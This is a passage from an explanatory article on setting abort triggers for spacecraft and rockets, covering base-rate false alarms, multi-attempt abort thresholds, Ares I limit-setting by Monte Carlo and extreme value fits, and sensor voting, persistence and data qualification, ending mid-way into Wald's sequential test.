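Suppose hazards occur in 1 per cent of descents, and the trigger catches 95 per cent of them but also fires on 5 per cent of safe descents. Those rates sound good. Over 10,000 descents they give:

| | Hazard | Safe | Total |
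|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **Trigger stays silent** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 aborts, 495 (about 84 per cent) are false. The base rate of hazards is low, with 99 safe descents for every dangerous one, so false aborts on a small share of the safe descents outnumber correct aborts on nearly all the dangerous ones.

Aborting can be the right response to an alarm even when there are five false alarms for every true one, a rate that may make an engineer want to loosen the trigger or ignore it. After an alarm, the probability of a hazard is 95 in 590, or 16 per cent. If aborts are safe, aborting is right whenever losing the craft costs more than about 6.2 times (590/95) as much as an abort. If one abort in a hundred destroys the craft, the figure rises only to 6.6. Few owners of a deep-space probe would put the ratio that low while they can still make another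 attempt.

In the lower row of the table, where the trigger stays silent, 5 of 9,410 descents still meet a hazard, or one in 1,882. If losing the craft were more than 1,882 times as bad as an abort, the craft should abort even when the trigger is silent. So the trigger is useful when losing the craft is between about 6 and 1,900 times as bad as an abort. If it is 50 times as bad, the craft lost in 10,000 descents without a trigger would be equivalent to 5,000 aborts. With the trigger, the total is 590 aborts plus five lost craft, equivalent to 840 aborts.

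### Several attempts

A craft that aborts can often try again, in which case the cost of the abort depends on the value of the later attempts. Levitin and Xing (2024), in *Mission Aborting Policies and Multiattempt Missions*, describe work in this field as aiming either to balance the chances of mission success and system loss or to minimise the cost of the losses. Working with the chance of success removes the need to guess *C*.

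In a simple case, success is worth 1, and losing the craft or bringing it home with nothing is worth 0. Aborts are safe, but each uses up one attempt. On each attempt, the risk of continuing is known before the craft has to continue or abort. That risk is 1 per cent nine times in ten and 50 per cent one time in ten, independently of the other attempts.

Let *V(n)* be the chance of eventual success with *n* attempts left, if the craft always makes the better choice. With no attempts left, *V(0)* = 0. On any attempt, continuing succeeds with a probability of 1 minus the risk, and aborting leaves the craft with *V(n − 1)*. It should take whichever is larger, so:

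*V(n) = 0.9 × max(0.99, V(n − 1)) + 0.1 × max(0.50, V(n − 1))*

On the last attempt, the craft continues at any risk because an abort would leave it no further attempts, so *V(1)* = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941. With two attempts left, it continues at a risk of 1 per cent but aborts at 50 per cent, because aborting leaves a 0.941 chance of success and continuing only 0.50. This gives *V(2)* = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.941 = 0.985. The same calculation gives *V(3)* = 0.990.

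Aborting is right when the risk is greater than *1 − V(n − 1)*:

| Attempts left, including this one | Abort if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 1 | Never abort |

This is the one-shot rule with *L* = 1, *a* = 0 and *C* equal to the chance of success that the craft gives up by waiting. A craft that unexpectedly met a risk of 3 per cent should abort if it has three attempts left but continue if it has two. More attempts lower the threshold towards 1 per cent but never below it, because no later attempt can have more than a 99 per cent chance of success.

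Although the example gives the craft itself no value, aborting still raises the chance of success from 94.1 per cent with one attempt to 98.5 per cent with two. *Optimal Abort Rules for Multiattempt Missions* (2019) finds the same in a more detailed model, where aborting can maximise overall success even when survival matters little. *New optimal mission abort policies for coherent system* (Karimi et al., 2025) reports that later work covers missions with a limited number of attempts, a limit that applies to any asteroid probe with a departure date.

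This reasoning assumes that the risks of each attempt are independent. If the 50 per cent risk comes from a surface that is rough everywhere, the next attempt will carry the same risk, and an abort only uses up time. Engineers need a reason to expect a second attempt to go better before they rely on it, such as a different site or a repaired sensor.

Small changes to the example change the thresholds a lot. In the second row of the next table, the craft already carries a sample, and bringing it home is worth 0.8 of full success. In the third row, each abort uses up propellant that would have allowed one more attempt. In the last row, one abort in a hundred destroys the craft.

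| | Three attempts left | Two left | One left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1.5% | 5.9% | Never abort |
| Sample already aboard | 1.2% | 2.9% | 20% |
| Abort uses up a further attempt | 5.9% | Never abort | Never abort |
| Abort destroys the craft 1 time in 100 | 2.6% | 6.8% | Never abort |

Having a sample aboard changes the abort threshold most on the last attempt. An empty craft then has nothing to lose by continuing, but one carrying a sample should abort if the risk exceeds 20 per cent. If the first sample were worth more than 0.99 of full success, the craft should return without trying again. Scarce propellant raises the threshold, because each abort leaves fewer chances.

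A single mission can pass through several of these situations, so one fixed threshold will be wrong for part of it. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2026), in *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions*, study cases where resources are limited and the cost of losing the system changes between phases. Hayabusa's team reduced the safeguards for its second sampling attempt, a change in the direction the basic case gives for a last try, though nothing suggests the team used such a model.

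### If the numbers are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these costs and probabilities, so the formula may only make a guess look precise. Sun and colleagues call their mission-failure cost "more subjective" than the cost of the drone. Lo and colleagues write that some of their inputs have rather large uncertainties and that the calculation always rests on engineering judgements.

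Any threshold is the best one for some ratio of error costs, so a programme that sets a threshold without stating those costs still implies a ratio. According to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), reducing launch risk to the lowest possible level regardless of cost would make spaceflight unaffordable. An unstated ratio can also be a strange one. Lo and colleagues outline a method, which the Space Launch System team did not carry out, for adding abort triggers one at a time until the next trigger's gain in crew safety falls close to the extra probability of losing a mission to a false alarm. Taken literally, this rule counts losing a crew as no worse than losing a mission. A programme that thinks a crew is worth ten missions should keep adding triggers until the gain is a tenth of the added mission risk.

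Engineers can calculate how much harm a bad guess at the cost ratio does. Suppose the invented sensor is used where 1 per cent of descents have hazards, aborts are safe and the true cost ratio is 100. At the best threshold, the combined cost of errors and aborts is equivalent to 0.32 aborts per descent. The table shows what happens if the designer assumes the wrong ratio.

| Assumed cost ratio (true value 100) | Threshold the designer sets | Extra expected cost |
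|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 84% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.0 | None |
| 200 | 0.7 | 9% |
| 1,000 | −0.2 | 79% |

A twofold error in the cost ratio, in either direction, adds 9 per cent to the trigger's cost, and a threefold error adds a little over 20. Even with a tenfold error, the cost is about 0.6 aborts per descent, compared with 1 for always continuing or always aborting. The rule multiplies the cost ratio by the odds of a hazard, so an error in the odds has the same effect as an equal error in the ratio, and a threefold error in each can combine into a ninefold one.

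Sometimes the designer needs only a break-even value. In the example with 84 per cent false aborts, the designer only has to judge whether losing the craft is worse than 6.2 aborts. This break-even ratio depends on the hazard rate. It is 2.7 if hazards occur in 3 per cent of descents, and 54 if they occur in 0.1 per cent. A team that is sure losing the craft is more than 54 times as bad as an abort can obey the alarm without estimating the hazard rate more precisely. A team that puts the ratio at around 20 needs to measure the hazard rate first.

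Sun and colleagues also varied the cost of mission failure, and their policy still outperformed simpler rules, which generally cost 2 to 18 per cent more. That supports their method, but it doesn't show how a policy optimised for one failure cost performs when the actual cost is different.

The objection still holds in three cases. First, an estimate for a rare hazard can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the table shows that errors of that size lead to large losses. Second, *p* leaves out any danger that nobody has listed, however carefully the team varies the other numbers. Third, some disagreements about *L* are about values, so measurement can't settle them. Lo and colleagues describe one at NASA, where a Space Launch System flight may cost up to a billion dollars and an unnecessary abort could put the whole programme at risk. The engineers were therefore unwilling to accept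 many false alarms for the sake of crew safety. The right balance was still under debate when Lo and colleagues wrote.

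## Set the limit from simulated flights and test it against simulated failures

To calculate the best threshold, engineers need to know how often a safe flight produces each reading. Those frequencies were given for the invented sensor, but a real project has to work them out, usually before the craft has flown. NASA engineers did so for Ares I, a rocket designed to carry astronauts in the Orion capsule and cancelled in 2010. *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, by Hanson, Hill and Beard, describes the method. The engineers simulated thousands of normal flights, chose an acceptable chance of a false abort, and set each limit beyond almost all the readings from those flights. Then they simulated failures and counted how often the crew would escape in time.

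Their triggers were for loss of control, when a rocket swings away from its planned direction and can break up under the load. The flight computer already tracks how fast the rocket is turning, how far that rate is from the commanded rate, and how far the rocket points from the commanded direction. If one of these goes well outside its normal range, something has failed, and the crew can leave before anyone knows the cause. Such a trigger also covers failures nobody thought to list, as long as they make the rocket swing.

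### Why a higher limit means a later abort

Hanson and colleagues begin with the ways to lose a crew:

*chance of losing the crew = (needed aborts + false aborts) × (1 − abort effectiveness) + missed failures*

Needed aborts, false aborts and missed failures are each given as a share of all flights. Abort effectiveness is the share of aborts that the crew survives through landing and recovery.

The engineers then leave out missed failures, because the sensors are reliable and have backups, and a rocket that is losing control usually turns faster and faster, so it will eventually cross even a high limit. By then the structure may have failed, or the capsule may be unable to separate safely. A limit that is too high therefore makes aborts less effective, so the engineers have to balance false aborts against escape time.

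That simplification holds only if the reading grows as the danger develops. The reflection from a small rock may not reach a high limit before contact, so designers of obstacle sensors still have to include missed hazards in the calculation.

### Where the bell curve failed

The Ares I team used Monte Carlo simulation, varying the wind, the engine's performance and many other conditions at random from one simulated flight to the next. The runs covered winter and summer, both ends of the launch window, and slower and faster versions of the rocket.

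At first the team assumed that the readings followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. At a series of points along the flight, it calculated the average and standard deviation and set the limit about 4.8 standard deviations above the average, which a Gaussian reading has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. The team then repeated sets of 2,000 normal flights, changing only the random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random draws. Some of these flights crossed the limits and would have ended in false aborts. If the chance of a false abort had been one in a million per flight, only about one set in 500 would have contained one.

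Most of the data also failed the Anderson-Darling test, a standard check for a bell curve. Near 120,000 feet (37 kilometres), one of the team's 2,000 simulated flights gave a value about six standard deviations from the mean, which a bell curve would produce about once in a billion flights. *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis*, an earlier paper by the same engineers, shows pointing errors in which the largest value is sometimes more than twice the 95th percentile. The engineers found this unsurprising because the control system responds to disturbances in a highly nonlinear way.

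### Fitting only the tail

An average and a standard deviation mostly describe ordinary flights, but an abort limit depends on the rarest ones. The team therefore fitted a curve to only the top 5 per cent of values, which is 100 values from 2,000 flights. It used the generalized Pareto distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers also use for rare events:

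*F(x) = 1 − [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)*

*F(x)* is the share of tail values that are no larger than *x*. The tail starts at *μ*. The scale, *σ*, sets how widely the tail values spread, and the shape, *ξ*, sets how slowly the tail thins out. Very large values remain possible when *ξ* is positive, but the tail ends at a maximum when *ξ* is negative.

To find the limit that a reading exceeds with a small probability *q*, Hanson and colleagues turn the formula round:

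*limit = μ + (σ/ξ) × [q^(−ξ) − 1]*

If the tail starts too low, ordinary flights distort the fit, but starting it too high leaves too few values to fit. The Ares I studies found that the top 5 per cent was adequate.

The fitted shape gave the team more trouble, because it varied so much with altitude that the limit had large spikes. So the team set the shape to zero everywhere, accepting a slightly worse fit in return for a smooth limit. The formula then becomes:

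*limit = μ + σ × ln(1/q)*

### One target for many altitudes

A rocket can cross its limit at any altitude, so a small chance of crossing it at each altitude adds up over the flight. But readings at neighbouring altitudes are similar, so they don't count as separate chances. Hanson and colleagues estimate how far apart two altitudes must be before the correlation between their readings drops below a chosen value, such as 0.5. They call this distance the correlation height and divide the flight into slices of that height.

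In their example, the correlation height is 2,000 feet and the flight covers 200,000 feet, which gives 100 slices. To keep the total chance of a false abort to one in a million (10⁻⁶), the chance in each slice can be at most one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸). Using 10⁻⁶ for every slice would bring the total close to one in 10,000. A correlation cut-off above 0.5 makes the slices thinner and the target for each one stricter.

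This accumulation could have caused some of the false aborts in the Gaussian tests. If each of 100 slices has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false abort, nearly one in five sets of 2,000 flights would contain at least one. But accumulation can't explain the value six standard deviations out, because a value that extreme is improbable at a single altitude.

False alarms also add up across triggers. If seven triggers each have a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per flight, their combined chance can be up to seven in a million, so a programme with a false-alarm target for the whole vehicle has to divide that target among the triggers.

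### A worked example

Suppose the top 5 per cent of turn rates at one altitude start at 1.0 degree per second, with a scale of 0.1 degrees per second and a shape of zero. If *q* is 10⁻⁸, the limit is 1.0 + 0.1 × ln(10⁸), or 2.84 degrees per second.

The limit depends on whether *q* is the chance across all flights or only among those in the tail. The fitted curve describes only readings in the tail, which 5 per cent of flights reach. The published formula uses the target directly, as if every flight were in the tail. For an overall chance of 10⁻⁸, the chance within the tail should be 10⁻⁸/0.05, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, which lowers the limit to 2.54. The table gives the limit for both meanings of *q*, with and without the correction for slices.

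| Target at each altitude | Target used directly | Target adjusted for the 5 per cent tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (no correction for slices) | 2.38 degrees per second | 2.08 degrees per second |
| 10⁻⁸ (corrected for 100 slices) | 2.84 degrees per second | 2.54 degrees per second |

Using the target directly gives fewer false aborts, because the real rate would be a twentieth of the target. But it also delays the abort. If a failing rocket's turn rate grows by 1 degree per second every second, the extra 0.3 degrees per second adds a delay of 0.3 seconds. That can be dangerous, because a crew's chance of escape can fall sharply within half a second.

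In the same example, the fitted shape caused spikes because small errors in it move the limit a lot. With 100 tail values, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1. A shape of −0.1 would put the limit at 1.84 degrees per second, and a shape of +0.1 would put it at 6.31. With 1,000 tail values, from 20,000 flights, the standard error drops to about 0.03, and the limit would lie between about 2.4 and 3.5. Setting the shape to zero removes this scatter, but it assumes that the tail thins out at a particular rate far beyond any simulated flight.

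### Margins added by hand

Even the new fit sometimes gave a poor limit. When one simulated flight lay far outside a tight group, the calculated limit could be lower than a value the simulation had already produced without any failure. The limit could also be needlessly strict in calm parts of the flight. In one example, the largest simulated turn rate at high altitudes was only about 0.5 degrees per second, and a slightly higher rate would not have endangered the rocket.

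The team made three adjustments:

- It kept the limit at least a minimum distance above the largest simulated value.
- It held the limit up over a range of altitudes around each peak, because a real rocket might reach the peak slightly higher or lower than in the simulation.
- It added an allowance for severe gusts, because the simulated flights included only light to moderate ones. To calculate it, the team modelled a flexible rocket and timed the gusts to disturb it as much as possible.

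The team chose the sizes of the first two margins by engineering judgement. The final limit therefore has no exact false-abort probability, and the statistics don't justify calling it a one-in-a-million limit. The margins protect against errors that don't show up in the fit, including mistakes in the model of the rocket. But they also delay aborts, so the team had to check them against simulated failures.

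### Limits that follow the flight

Normal turn rates change during the ascent, so a single limit high enough for the roughest part of the flight would delay aborts everywhere else. Apollo's Saturn V rocket used a constant limit on its pitch and yaw rates and switched once to a different constant, partly because computers of the time could examine only a few failures. Ares I could use a limit that changed continuously.

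Hanson and colleagues recommend tying the limit to altitude instead of time during the first stage, because a slow rocket meets the strongest air loads later than a fast one but at about the same altitude. After the first stage drops away, they measure altitude from the point of separation. Near orbit they use speed, because the engine shuts down at a target speed. The first seconds of flight need their own limits because the rocket is close to the launch tower and may steer away from it.

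They also found that some limits could be loose. The rocket could usually reach orbit even if it rolled to the wrong angle, so that error did not call for an abort. Where the air is thin and the crew has plenty of time, they suggest raising limits to let temporary problems clear.

In the simulations, the crew escaped more often when the team used unfiltered data and a higher limit. Filtering smoothed the readings and lowered their peaks, so the team could set a lower limit for the same false-abort rate, but it also delayed the signal.

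### Combining two measurements

A trigger can respond sooner if it combines measurements. Suppose pitch and yaw, the rocket's two sideways turning motions, each have a limit of 3 degrees per second. A rocket turning equally in both can reach a total rate of 4.2 degrees per second before either trigger fires. A limit on the total rate catches this sooner, although engineers may have to set it slightly above 3 to avoid more false aborts.

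The Ares I team also plotted the turn rate against the pointing error for normal flights and drew an ellipse around the points, so that a moderately high rate together with a moderately large error could cause an abort. To size the ellipse, the team divided each quantity by its standard deviation, combined the two into a single distance from the centre, and fitted the tail of that distance's distribution as before.

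The ellipse helps most when the rate and the error grow together, for example when the actuator that swivels the engine nozzle sticks in place. If the actuator jams at its maximum angle instead, the turn rate rises so fast that the ordinary rate limit usually catches the failure as soon as the ellipse does.

The method works only where normal readings form a reasonably regular cloud. They did so 55 seconds into the flight but not at 24 seconds, when differences in how the rocket tipped over after lift-off skewed the data. At 100 seconds the ellipse was so narrow that it offered little advantage. The team used the combined trigger only during the period of high air pressure on the rocket, when the data were suitable and the crew had the least time.

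### Simulate failures and count the escapes

The team then tested whether these limits gave the crew enough time. In each simulated flight, they introduced one failure at a random moment, such as a stuck actuator, a damaged nozzle or a hole burning through the side of a solid rocket booster. When the first trigger fired, the simulation added the time needed to confirm the problem, command the abort and bring the escape motor up to thrust. It then checked whether the rocket had by then passed a point at which the team would count the crew as lost. These points included structural failure, a collision with the launch tower and a turn too fast for the capsule to separate.

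Hanson and colleagues count a case as a success if the crew leaves a doomed rocket in time, or if the rocket survives the failure and the trigger does not fire. Suppose that 1,200 of 2,000 failures destroy the rocket, and the crew escapes in 1,080 of those. The rocket survives the other 800, but the trigger fires in 40 of them, leaving 760 successes. The success rate is (1,080 + 760) / 2,000, or 92 per cent.

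The success rate depends on which failures the engineers include. Adding 2,000 harmless failures that never set off the trigger would raise it to 96 per cent without saving any more crews. The share of doomed rockets that the crew escapes is a more useful measure of crew safety, and it is 90 per cent in both cases.

Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that randomly timed failures are unlikely to include the worst case, a failure at the moment of greatest load on the flight with the worst winds. Failures just before orbit also need attention, because the rocket is then light and turns quickly. The escape motor has usually been jettisoned by that stage, so the engine has to shut down before the capsule can separate.

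If too few crews escape, engineers can lower the limit for that part of the flight and accept more false aborts. They can also add a sensor, shorten the delay before the capsule leaves, or strengthen the vehicle. Hanson and colleagues reject a general rule of setting the limit just before the point where the capsule can no longer get away. Such a limit would cause false aborts if that point lies inside the range of normal flight, and would keep the crew on a failing rocket longer than necessary if it lies far outside.

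NASA has since simulated failures in the Space Launch System's sensors. *Artemis II Inertial Sensor Failure & Abort Condition Study* covers the three units that measure the rocket's motion and looks for the phases of flight in which a failure could cause the loss of the mission or the crew.

### Choosing which triggers to carry

A rocket can have many abort triggers, but each one adds some risk of a false abort. The Space Launch System team compared candidates by their loss-of-crew benefit, which Lo and colleagues define as the probability per flight that a trigger saves the crew.

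The team listed the ways a mission could fail in each phase of flight and estimated the probability of each failure. For each one, it worked out which triggers would detect it, which would do so first, and how much warning they would give. It then used tables from explosion models to convert the warning time into a chance of survival.

Lo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an invented failure that occurs once in 100,000 flights. Trigger A would be first to detect 80 per cent of cases and trigger B the other 20 per cent, but each misses 5 per cent of its share. A backup, trigger C, catches 99 per cent of what they miss. For every 100 such failures, the results are:

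| Trigger | Failures detected | Chance that the crew survives | Crews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 90% | 68.4 |
| B | 19 | 40% | 7.6 |
| C (backup) | 4.95 | 10% | 0.5 |
| **All three** | **99.95** | | **76.5** |

The triggers detect almost every failure, but nearly a quarter of the crews die because the warning comes too late. Even if the backup, trigger C, never missed a failure, it would save only 0.005 more crews. Earlier detection of the failures that trigger B catches could save up to about ten more crews, if it raised the chance of surviving those failures to 90 per cent.

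Multiplying the 76.5 per cent by the probability of the failure gives a benefit of 7.65 crews saved per million flights. The team added up these benefits over all the failures on its list. Lo and colleagues give another simple example of how much benefit a rocket may need. If 10 per cent of missions fail and every failure would kill the crew without an abort, aborts must save the crew on at least 9 per cent of flights to meet a requirement that no more than 1 per cent of crews be lost.

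These totals are reliable for a whole set of triggers, but they can exaggerate the value of a single one. Lo and colleagues give all the credit to whichever trigger fires first, even if another would have fired moments later. Suppose trigger B could also detect the failures that A normally catches, also missing 5 per cent of them and giving the crew a 40 per cent chance of survival. Without A, the crew would then survive 38.5 failures in 100, so A would really save 38 crews, not the 68.4 in the table. Measuring what each trigger adds to the others avoids this problem, but the result depends on the order in which engineers add them.

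The Space Launch System team completed its baseline set using the simpler method. The benefit figures played a significant part in the choice, alongside cost, schedule and false-alarm rates. For each trigger, the team also calculated a worst case from the shortest warning and the most pessimistic explosion model, and a best case from the longest warning and the most optimistic model. The resulting range shows how far the estimate could move, but not the probability that the true value lies inside it.

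### When the model of normal flight is wrong

All of these limits depend on how accurately the simulation models normal flight. If the simulated rocket is steadier than the real one, the limits will be too low and cause false aborts, and if it is less steady, they will be too high and delay the crew's escape. Hanson and colleagues warn about both errors and cite them as one reason for the margins added by hand.

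A modest error in the tail of the simulated distribution can greatly increase the chance of a false abort. In the worked example, a limit of 2.54 degrees per second meets the target of one false abort in a million flights. If the tail of the real rocket's distribution had a scale of 0.15 instead of 0.1 at every altitude, the chance would be about one in 6,000, or 170 times the target. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because every run would contain the same error.

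Hanson and colleagues recommend test flights to check the model before the triggers can start an abort. A few flights can show that the real rocket regularly turns faster than the simulated one, but they can't confirm a false-abort rate of one in a million. Even 2,000 flights without a false abort would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about one in 670. Confirming one in a million at that confidence would take about 3 million flights without a false abort.

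Earlier data are useful only if someone compares them with the limit. NEAR's first engine firing had already shown the start-up jolt that later stopped its rendezvous burn. Ground tests can also reveal a limit that is too tight. When NASA fired the Space Launch System's core stage on a test stand in January 2021, an automatic cut-off ended the test early. Klotz explains in *NASA Mulls Next Step After SLS Hot-Fire Abort* that engineers had set conservative limits because they were wary of damaging flight hardware. According to Behind the Black's *SLS static fire abort not caused by malfunction but too-tight parameters*, NASA found that the limits, not a malfunction, had caused the shutdown. On a test stand, a cautious limit means at most repeating the test, but in flight the same limit could end the mission.

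The Space Launch System team could draw on groups that already modelled explosions, flight control and failure rates. Lo and colleagues expect that robotic projects without those resources would need a simpler version of the process. An asteroid mission also has to model how an unexplored surface will look to its sensors, which rocket designers don't have to do. Engineers can simulate the probe's motion from known physics, but before arrival they have little evidence of how rough the ground will be or how brightly it will reflect.

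## Decide how much sensor evidence to require

A limit works only if the readings are right. Sensors crack, cables come loose and electronics freeze. A single bad reading can end a safe flight or hide a real danger. Engineers have four main ways to prevent this, and each affects false alarms, missed hazards and delay differently.

| Method | False alarms | Missed hazards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
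| Extra sensors, any of which can cause an abort | More | Fewer | None |
| Voting or averaging | Usually fewer | Fewer with a majority vote; an average can let one bad sensor hide a hazard | Almost none |
| Persistence | Fewer, if errors are brief | More, if the hazard shows only briefly | The time spent confirming |
| Sensor data qualification | Fewer, if it rejects bad readings | Fewer, or more if it rejects good ones | The time needed to confirm a fault |

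### Four sensors and one average

Melcher and colleagues work through a trigger for low pressure in a rocket, which can signal a propellant leak that may lead to an explosion. Four sensors measure the pressure on a scale from 0 to 60 pounds per square inch (psi). The flight computer averages them and recommends an abort if the average falls below 25 psi.

| True pressure | Faulty sensors | Average | Result |
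|---|---|---|---|
| 40 psi (normal) | One reads 0 | 30 psi | No abort, correctly |
| 40 psi (normal) | Two read 0 | 20 psi | False abort |
| 20 psi (dangerous) | One reads 60 | 30 psi | Missed hazard |

In the same design, it takes two faulty sensors to cause a false abort but only one to miss a hazard. Each faulty sensor shifts the average by 10 psi. Normal pressure is 15 psi above the limit, so one faulty sensor can't pull the average below it. The dangerous pressure is only 5 psi below the limit, so one faulty sensor can push the average above it and prevent the abort.

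If the pressure kept falling, the three good sensors would bring the average below the limit once the true pressure dropped under 13.3 psi, so the fault would delay the abort rather than prevent it. Any faulty reading above 40 psi, not just one of 60, would hide a true pressure of 20 psi, so a sensor stuck just above its normal value is enough.

Melcher and colleagues chose averaging to keep the example simple and mention selecting the middle value as an alternative. With four sensors, that can mean ignoring the highest and lowest readings and averaging the other two. Readings of 20, 20, 20 and 60 psi then give 20 psi, and the trigger fires. This method tolerates one sensor that reads too high or too low, but two that fail the same way can still make the result wrong.

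### How many readings must agree

In a vote, the software compares each reading with the limit and aborts if enough of them are beyond it. Suppose each reading has a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing the limit when all is well and a 10 per cent chance of staying inside it during a real hazard. If the errors are independent, three readings give:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the hazard |
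|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 3 in a million | 2.8% |
| All three | 1 in a billion | 27% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms and still misses fewer hazards than a single sensor. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of hazards.

Fussell and Rahaman (2018), in *Knowing When to Stop*, compare several arrangements for a crewed rocket, using invented but realistic failure rates. In their example, a sensor that fails low hides a danger and one that fails high causes an abort.

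| Arrangement | Fails to abort when needed | Aborts without cause | Either error, including software faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two sensors, either can abort | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| Four sensors, three must agree | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| Two sensors plus one for a different quantity, any can abort | Less than 1 in a billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

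Fussell and Rahaman favour voting because it reduces both false alarms and missed hazards, although four sensors add weight and cost. Software faults make up more than 60 per cent of the risk that remains with voting, so adding more sensors would achieve little.

The last column can mislead because it adds the two errors as if they were equally serious and equally likely to matter. A sensor that can't detect danger does harm only on a flight that needs an abort, but a false abort can spoil any flight. Leaving software aside, if one flight in 100 needs an abort, adding the third sensor to the pair is worthwhile only when a missed abort is at least 165 times as bad as a false one, which may well be the case with a crew aboard.

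### Persistence and the time it takes

The same arithmetic applies when one sensor takes three readings in a row. If each reading has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

Requiring several hazard readings in a row greatly reduces false alarms because a trigger checks so many readings. At ten per second, it checks 6,000 in ten minutes. If a single hazard reading could fire it, it would raise a false alarm on more than 99 per cent of safe flights. If it needed three in a row, it would do so on about six safe flights in a million.

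Real noise often lasts longer than one reading. Suppose that after one false reading, the next has a 50 per cent chance of being false too. The chance of three in a row is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000, which is 250,000 times the chance if the readings were independent. Over the same ten minutes, about half of safe flights would end in a false alarm. A sensor stuck beyond the limit will cause a false alarm however many readings in a row the persistence test requires.

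Engineers can make the readings more independent by spacing them further apart than a typical disturbance lasts, but this takes longer. At ten readings per second, the third reading arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. If disturbances last half a second, the readings must be more than half a second apart, and the wait exceeds one second. A slow asteroid probe can easily wait that long, but a rocket crew may not be able to.

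A persistence rule can allow for an occasional odd reading without restarting the count. For example, the International Space Station manoeuvres to avoid debris when the probability of a collision exceeds one in 10,000 and the predicted geometry has been stable for three of the last four updates, according to Carpenter and Markley's *Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Space Object Conjunction Assessment*.

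### Rejecting bad data before the trigger uses it

The simplest way to qualify sensor data is to reject physically implausible values. In the pressure example, checks near zero and near 60 psi would remove sensors that had failed completely, and the average of the rest would be correct.

A stuck sensor with a plausible reading requires a comparison with other sensors. Melcher (2010), in *Sensor Data Qualification for Ares*, describes the method for the Ares I rocket:

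1. The software estimates what each sensor should read from the others, for example by calculating a flow rate from the pressures on either side of a narrow opening.
2. It checks whether the difference between each estimate and the measurement is too large.
3. It counts how many of these comparisons have failed for each sensor. In one scheme, all three must fail if the sensor has three, and four must fail if it has five.
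4. If the failures persist, it disqualifies the sensor.

Tech Briefs reports that the Ares software kept "strike counters" for each sensor and each check, and marked a sensor as permanently failed only after repeated faults.

The sensors that detect when a propellant tank is running dry need a different check because they give only two values, wet or dry, and both are plausible. *Discrete Data Qualification System and Method Comprising Noise Series Fault Detection* (2013) describes software that looks for an unreasonable pattern of noise over a series of readings.

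Qualification can also reject a correct reading, as one lunar lander did with its altitude data. In Melcher's tests on a water-flow rig, engineers simulated a blocked opening that made two pressure sensors read too high by the same amount. The first version of the software rejected the working flow meter in three of four tests, probably because the faulty pressure sensors still agreed with each other and four of the six checks on the flow meter relied on one of them.

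A revised set of comparisons identified the two affected pressure sensors in all four tests, but took between 6 and 70 processing cycles to do so. A trigger could have used bad data in the meantime. Melcher concludes that the software can reject the wrong sensor if the comparisons are not truly independent, and can miss a fault if there are too few comparisons.

### When sensors fail together

The blocked opening is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate parts. Melcher and colleagues list loose cables, assembly errors, vibration during launch and design faults as possible causes.

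Such failures can undo most of the benefit of extra sensors. In the pressure example, each sensor has a seven-in-a-million chance of failing towards zero during a ten-minute flight. If failures were independent, the chance that all four failed would be about 2 in 10²¹. Melcher and colleagues assume that about 0.3 per cent of failure events affect all four sensors at once, which raises the chance to about 2 in 100 million.

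To find the total risk, they built a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted result back to the combinations of failures that can cause it. The leading contributors were all common-cause failures, and the chance of separate random failures was negligible by comparison. Common-cause failures in the flight computers' hardware accounted for about 76 per cent of the false-abort risk and 69 per cent of the missed-hazard risk, so better sensors alone would have removed only a small part of either.

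The same analysis calculates what qualification gained overall:

| Chance per million flights | False abort | Missed hazard, if one is present |
|---|---|---|
| Without qualification | 0.566 | 0.373 |
| Removed by qualification | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| Added by faults in the qualification software | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| **Net reduction** | **0.061 (10.7%)** | **0.038 (10.3%)** |

The failure data are partly fictitious because NASA couldn't publish the real figures for its Space Launch System, so the percentages illustrate the method and don't measure a real rocket's performance. Melcher and colleagues also assume that the qualification software fails as often as the flight software, an assumption they consider very conservative. If the qualification software never failed, the reductions would be about 14 and 15 per cent.

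The totals are also questionable because the fault tree counts the sensors as failed only if at least three of the four fail. In the averaging example, two failures are enough for a false abort and one is enough to miss a hazard. The paper's upper estimate implies a chance of about 21 in a million that at least one sensor fails high, more than 50 times the published total for missed hazards. Not every such failure would hide a hazard, since many failed sensors would give an intermediate reading. But if even a few per cent did, they would add more risk of a missed hazard than everything in the fault tree.

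### Wald's test: stop when the evidence is strong enough

Persistence requires the same number of readings whether they are barely beyond the limit or far beyond it. The statistician Abraham Wald published a more efficient method in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each reading, the software multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the readings so far and compares the result with two bounds:

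*abort when the combined ratio ≥ (1 − m) / f*

*continue the operation when the combined ratio ≤ m / (1 − f)*

Here *f* is the target false-alarm rate and *m* is the target rate of missed hazards. While the ratio is between the bounds, the software takes another reading. If both targets are 1 per cent, the craft aborts once the readings are 99 times as likely under a hazard as under safe conditions, and continues once they are 99 times as likely under safe conditions as under a hazard.

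The invented sensor with curves centred on 0 and 2 could produce this sequence:

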